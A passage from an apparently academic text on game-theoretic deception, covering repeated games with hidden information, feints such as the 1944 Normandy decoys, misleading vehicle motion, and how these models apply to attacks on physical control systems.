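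The deer are always in the north wood or always in the south wood, with equal probability, and only the poacher knows which. Every night the poacher visits one wood and the warden patrols one. The poacher gets 1 for finding the deer while the warden is in the other wood, and otherwise gets 0. In the morning, the warden sees from the tracks which wood the poacher visited, but not whether the poacher caught anything.

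| Poacher goes | Deer north, warden south | Deer north, warden north | Deer south, warden south | Deer south, warden north |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| South | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If there is only one night, the poacher goes where the deer are and gets 1/2 on average, because the warden has to guess. But if the poacher keeps doing this, the warden knows where the deer are after the first night and patrols that wood from then on. The poacher then gets nothing, so their long-run average is zero.

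The poacher can instead ignore what they know and toss a coin every night to choose a wood. They then visit the right wood half the time, and the warden can't tell which wood to guard, so the poacher averages 1/4.

In the long run, the poacher can't do better than by ignoring their knowledge of where the deer are. Let p be the probability the warden assigns to the deer being in the north wood. A poacher who ignores their knowledge can guarantee u(p) = p(1 − p) per night by going north with probability 1 − p. Aumann and Maschler proved that the informed player's long-run average is the concave envelope of u, the same construction as in Bayesian persuasion. Here u is concave, so the long-run average is u(p) itself, which is 1/4 when p = 1/2.

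The poacher gains from their knowledge only when their choice depends on it, and such choices change the warden's belief. The belief can't keep changing by much, because its expected squared changes add up to at most p(1 − p) over the whole game. This limits the informed player's extra gain over N rounds to at most a constant times √N, as *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) describes. For the poacher, the constant can be 1. Over 10,000 nights, they can expect at least 2,500 successes by tossing a coin, and no strategy guarantees more than 2,600.

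Knowledge is worth more if the game will end soon. With exactly two nights, the poacher should toss a coin on the first and go to the deer on the second. They get 3/4 in total, compared with 1/2 if they go to the deer on both nights.

### When the informed player should reveal something

Reversing the signs of the payoffs changes the answer. Suppose a convoy knows which of two roads is exposed. Each day the enemy waits on one road, and the convoy loses 1 if it takes the exposed road and meets the enemy there. The convoy should always take the other road. The enemy soon works out which road is exposed, but can't use the information. If the convoy ignored what it knew and tossed a coin, it would lose 1/4 a day on average. In this game u(p) = −p(1 − p), which is convex, and its concave envelope is zero.

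In another of Renault's examples, the informed player should reveal only part of what they know. They choose a row and the other player chooses left, middle or right. The table's columns show the informed player's payoffs in that order.

| Row | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 0, 2 | 0, 4, −2 |
| Bottom | 4, 0, −2 | 0, 4, 2 |

If the other player learns the state, they choose the middle column in state 1 and the left column in state 2, so the informed player gets zero. The informed player does no better by ignoring the state, because the other player can then choose the right-hand column. The informed player should instead pick the top row with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2, and then repeat the chosen row forever. After seeing "top", the other player thinks state 1 has probability 3/4. The three columns then give the informed player 3, 1 and 1 on average, so the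 informed player averages at least 1 in every round.

Aumann and Maschler's theorem also covers games where the uninformed player sees only a signal of each action, and *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) gives another proof of that version. In these games, the informed player can freely use their knowledge in ways that don't affect the signal. If rain washed away the poacher's tracks every night, the poacher could visit the deer every night and average 1/2.

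They could also average 1/2 if the deer moved to a random wood each day, because last night's tracks would not help predict where it will be tonight. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) studies slower changes between two states and finds that the informed player's best strategy can alternate between periods of hiding and revealing. This is another argument for the moving-target defence described earlier, because a controller that uses its current knowledge gives away less about the future if the plant keeps changing.

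### How well the repeated game fits a controller

Suppose the gain is either 0.6 or 1, with equal probability, and the disturbances have a variance of 1. A controller that uses its knowledge of the gain cancels each deviation exactly, but the attacker can then infer the gain from the first input. Like the poacher, the controller could instead ignore what it knows and use the input −0.8X_k in both cases, which raises the variance of the readings by only 4%.

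However, the attacker still sees how the plant responds. The attacker would need about 55 steps to identify the gain with an error probability of about 1%, by the formula for sequential tests in the previous section. The controller can delay the attacker by hiding its knowledge, but it can't keep the secret forever as the poacher can. Renault's general definition of a repeated game covers signals that depend on the hidden state, but the main theorem is for the simpler model in which only the players' actions reveal anything.

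Each night in the woods also starts afresh, whereas the furnace's temperature depends on what the controller did before. And the theorem concerns long-run averages, which are a poor measure of an attack that destroys the plant at step 60. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends part of the result to other payoffs that depend only on the long run. The informed player can still guarantee the concave envelope, but the uninformed player can't always stop them from getting more. Since changing any finite number of rounds doesn't affect these payoffs, they can't describe a single disaster either.

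### Feints

The poacher hides information by acting the same way in both states. An informed player can also act in a way that suggests the wrong state. *Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) gives the example of the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The Allies landed in Normandy but used inflatable tanks, false radio traffic and real manoeuvres to suggest that they were preparing to attack Calais. They dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy, and nineteen German divisions stayed at Calais after the landings.

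In Hendricks and McAfee's model, an attacker divides its forces between a real target and a decoy. The defender sees a noisy signal of which place is getting more, then divides its own forces. Unlike a cheap-talk message, a feint weakens the real attack because it uses forces that could have gone to the target.

The size of the feint depends on how well the defender can see. Suppose the defender sends half of its forces to a different place depending on the signal. If it sees poorly, sending 10% of the attacking forces to the decoy might mislead it 40% of the time. The attacker then gives up 10% of its forces to draw away an average of 20% of the defender's, so a small feint is worthwhile. If the defender sees well, the same feint might work only 1% of the time.

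A large feint could still fool a defender who sees well. But if the attacker always sent most of its forces to the decoy, the defender would learn to defend the place where it saw less activity. In equilibrium the attacker therefore randomises between sending everything to the real target and sending more than half to the decoy. Hendricks and McAfee find that in this case giving the defender an even clearer view can help the attacker, because it makes large feints easier.

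Unlike a client with a babbling adviser, the defender can't ignore the signal. If it did, the attacker would have no reason to waste forces on a decoy and would send everything to the real target. The signal would then be accurate, so the defender should use it.

Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) uses the same invasion to explain why lies that take no resources to tell can also work between enemies. Some players in its model are not fully rational. Their presence makes messages worth listening to, which gives rational players a chance to exploit them. According to Hendricks and McAfee, a rational sender in such a model can sometimes fool even a rational receiver.

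A controller could feint by acting as if the gain were different. With a true gain of 0.9, it could use the input −0.6X_k, so that an attacker that expected the controller to cancel every deviation would conclude that the gain was 0.6. This would raise the variance of the readings by about 10%. But the feint would fool only an attacker that relied on the inputs without checking the plant's response. Adding random noise to the inputs isn't a feint, because it doesn't point to any particular wrong gain.

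### Misleading through motion

A moving vehicle reveals information through its path. Kim and colleagues study a vehicle watched by an observer who knows how it normally moves and checks for deliberate deviations. The vehicle has to follow a target velocity, and it can also push its position away from where its velocity would take it. These pushes take effort and don't help with the task, so a vehicle that wasn't being used to mislead the observer would never make them.

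The vehicle's designer chooses a pattern of deceptive pushes and rewards the vehicle for making its path look more like that pattern, with λ setting the size of the reward. If the pattern is a constant push of 1, the penalty for a push of β is β²/2, and the noise has a variance of 1, then the vehicle's best push is λ.

The observer's sequential test compares "no push" with "a push of 1". On average, each step adds λ − 1/2 to the evidence of deception. If λ is 0.4, the evidence falls by an average of 0.1 per step, but noise moves it by much more. With error rates of 5%, the observer decides after about 12 steps on average and concludes about two times in three that there is no deception. If λ is 0.6, the observer detects the deception about two times in three.

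Small pushes can go undetected because the test is designed to detect the full pattern, and a push less than half that size looks more like no push. An observer who estimated the push instead would probably notice it, because the average unexplained movement over 100 steps would be about 0.4, four times its standard error.

Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues (2024), in *Deception in Differential Games*, study how attackers can deceive a defender by moving slowly. Two attackers try to reach a circular area, and the defender has to turn a gun turret at its centre towards each attacker in time to stop them. The defender knows where the attackers are but not whether their top speed is low or high. From some starting positions, the best direction to turn first depends on that speed. The table shows how many attackers get through.

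| Turret's choice | Slow attackers | Fast attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Try to stop both | 0 | 2 |
| Make sure of stopping one | 1 | 1 |

If the turret had to commit at the start and both speeds were equally likely, one attacker would get through on average, whichever option it chose. If it knew the speed, the average would be 0.5.

The turret can also watch before deciding, so fast attackers may benefit from moving slowly at first. Shishika and colleagues call a strategy "information-limiting" if the attackers never exceed the slow speed and move in the same way whatever their top speed is. Moving slowly usually leaves the attackers in a worse position, but Shishika and colleagues identify starting positions from which it forces the turret to guess. This is a physical version of the poacher's strategy. It can hide the attackers' top speed completely because both kinds of attacker can move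 slowly, whereas a plant's response always depends on its gain.

### Which attacks each model describes

Crawford and Sobel's intervals arise because the sender wants the receiver to know roughly what the state is, but would exaggerate if believed. A controller doesn't want the attacker to have even a rough idea of the gain, so there is no reason to expect intervals in its inputs.

Once the attacker takes over the signals, it becomes the sender and the controller becomes the receiver. If the controller knew that an attacker had sent the readings, it would ignore them. Forged readings can work only because readings are usually genuine, much as lies can work in Crawford's model because some players are not fully rational.

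The controller's test provides some evidence about who is sending the readings, as the attacker's detector did in the honeypot example. But if attacks are rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose 1% of test periods involve an attack, and the test detects 90% of attacks but gives a false alarm in 5% of normal periods. The probability of an attack after an alarm is then only about 15%. Khojasteh and colleagues' controller shuts the plant down at every alarm, which makes sense only if an undetected attack would do much more harm than a shutdown.

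| Situation | Who has the private knowledge | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor's owner wants a particular wrong estimate | The sensor's owner | Cheap talk, or persuasion if the reporting rule is fixed in advance |
| A defender chooses what an intruder can read | The defender | Bayesian persuasion |
| An attacker learns the plant by watching its controller | The controller | Aumann and Maschler's repeated game, with extra leakage from the plant |
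| An attacker forges readings | The attacker | A sender-receiver game with evidence, in which most senders are honest |
| One side uses decoys or misleading movements | The side that moves | Costly signals, as in the model of feints |
| Neither side knows the plant | Nobody | Two parties learning from the same data |
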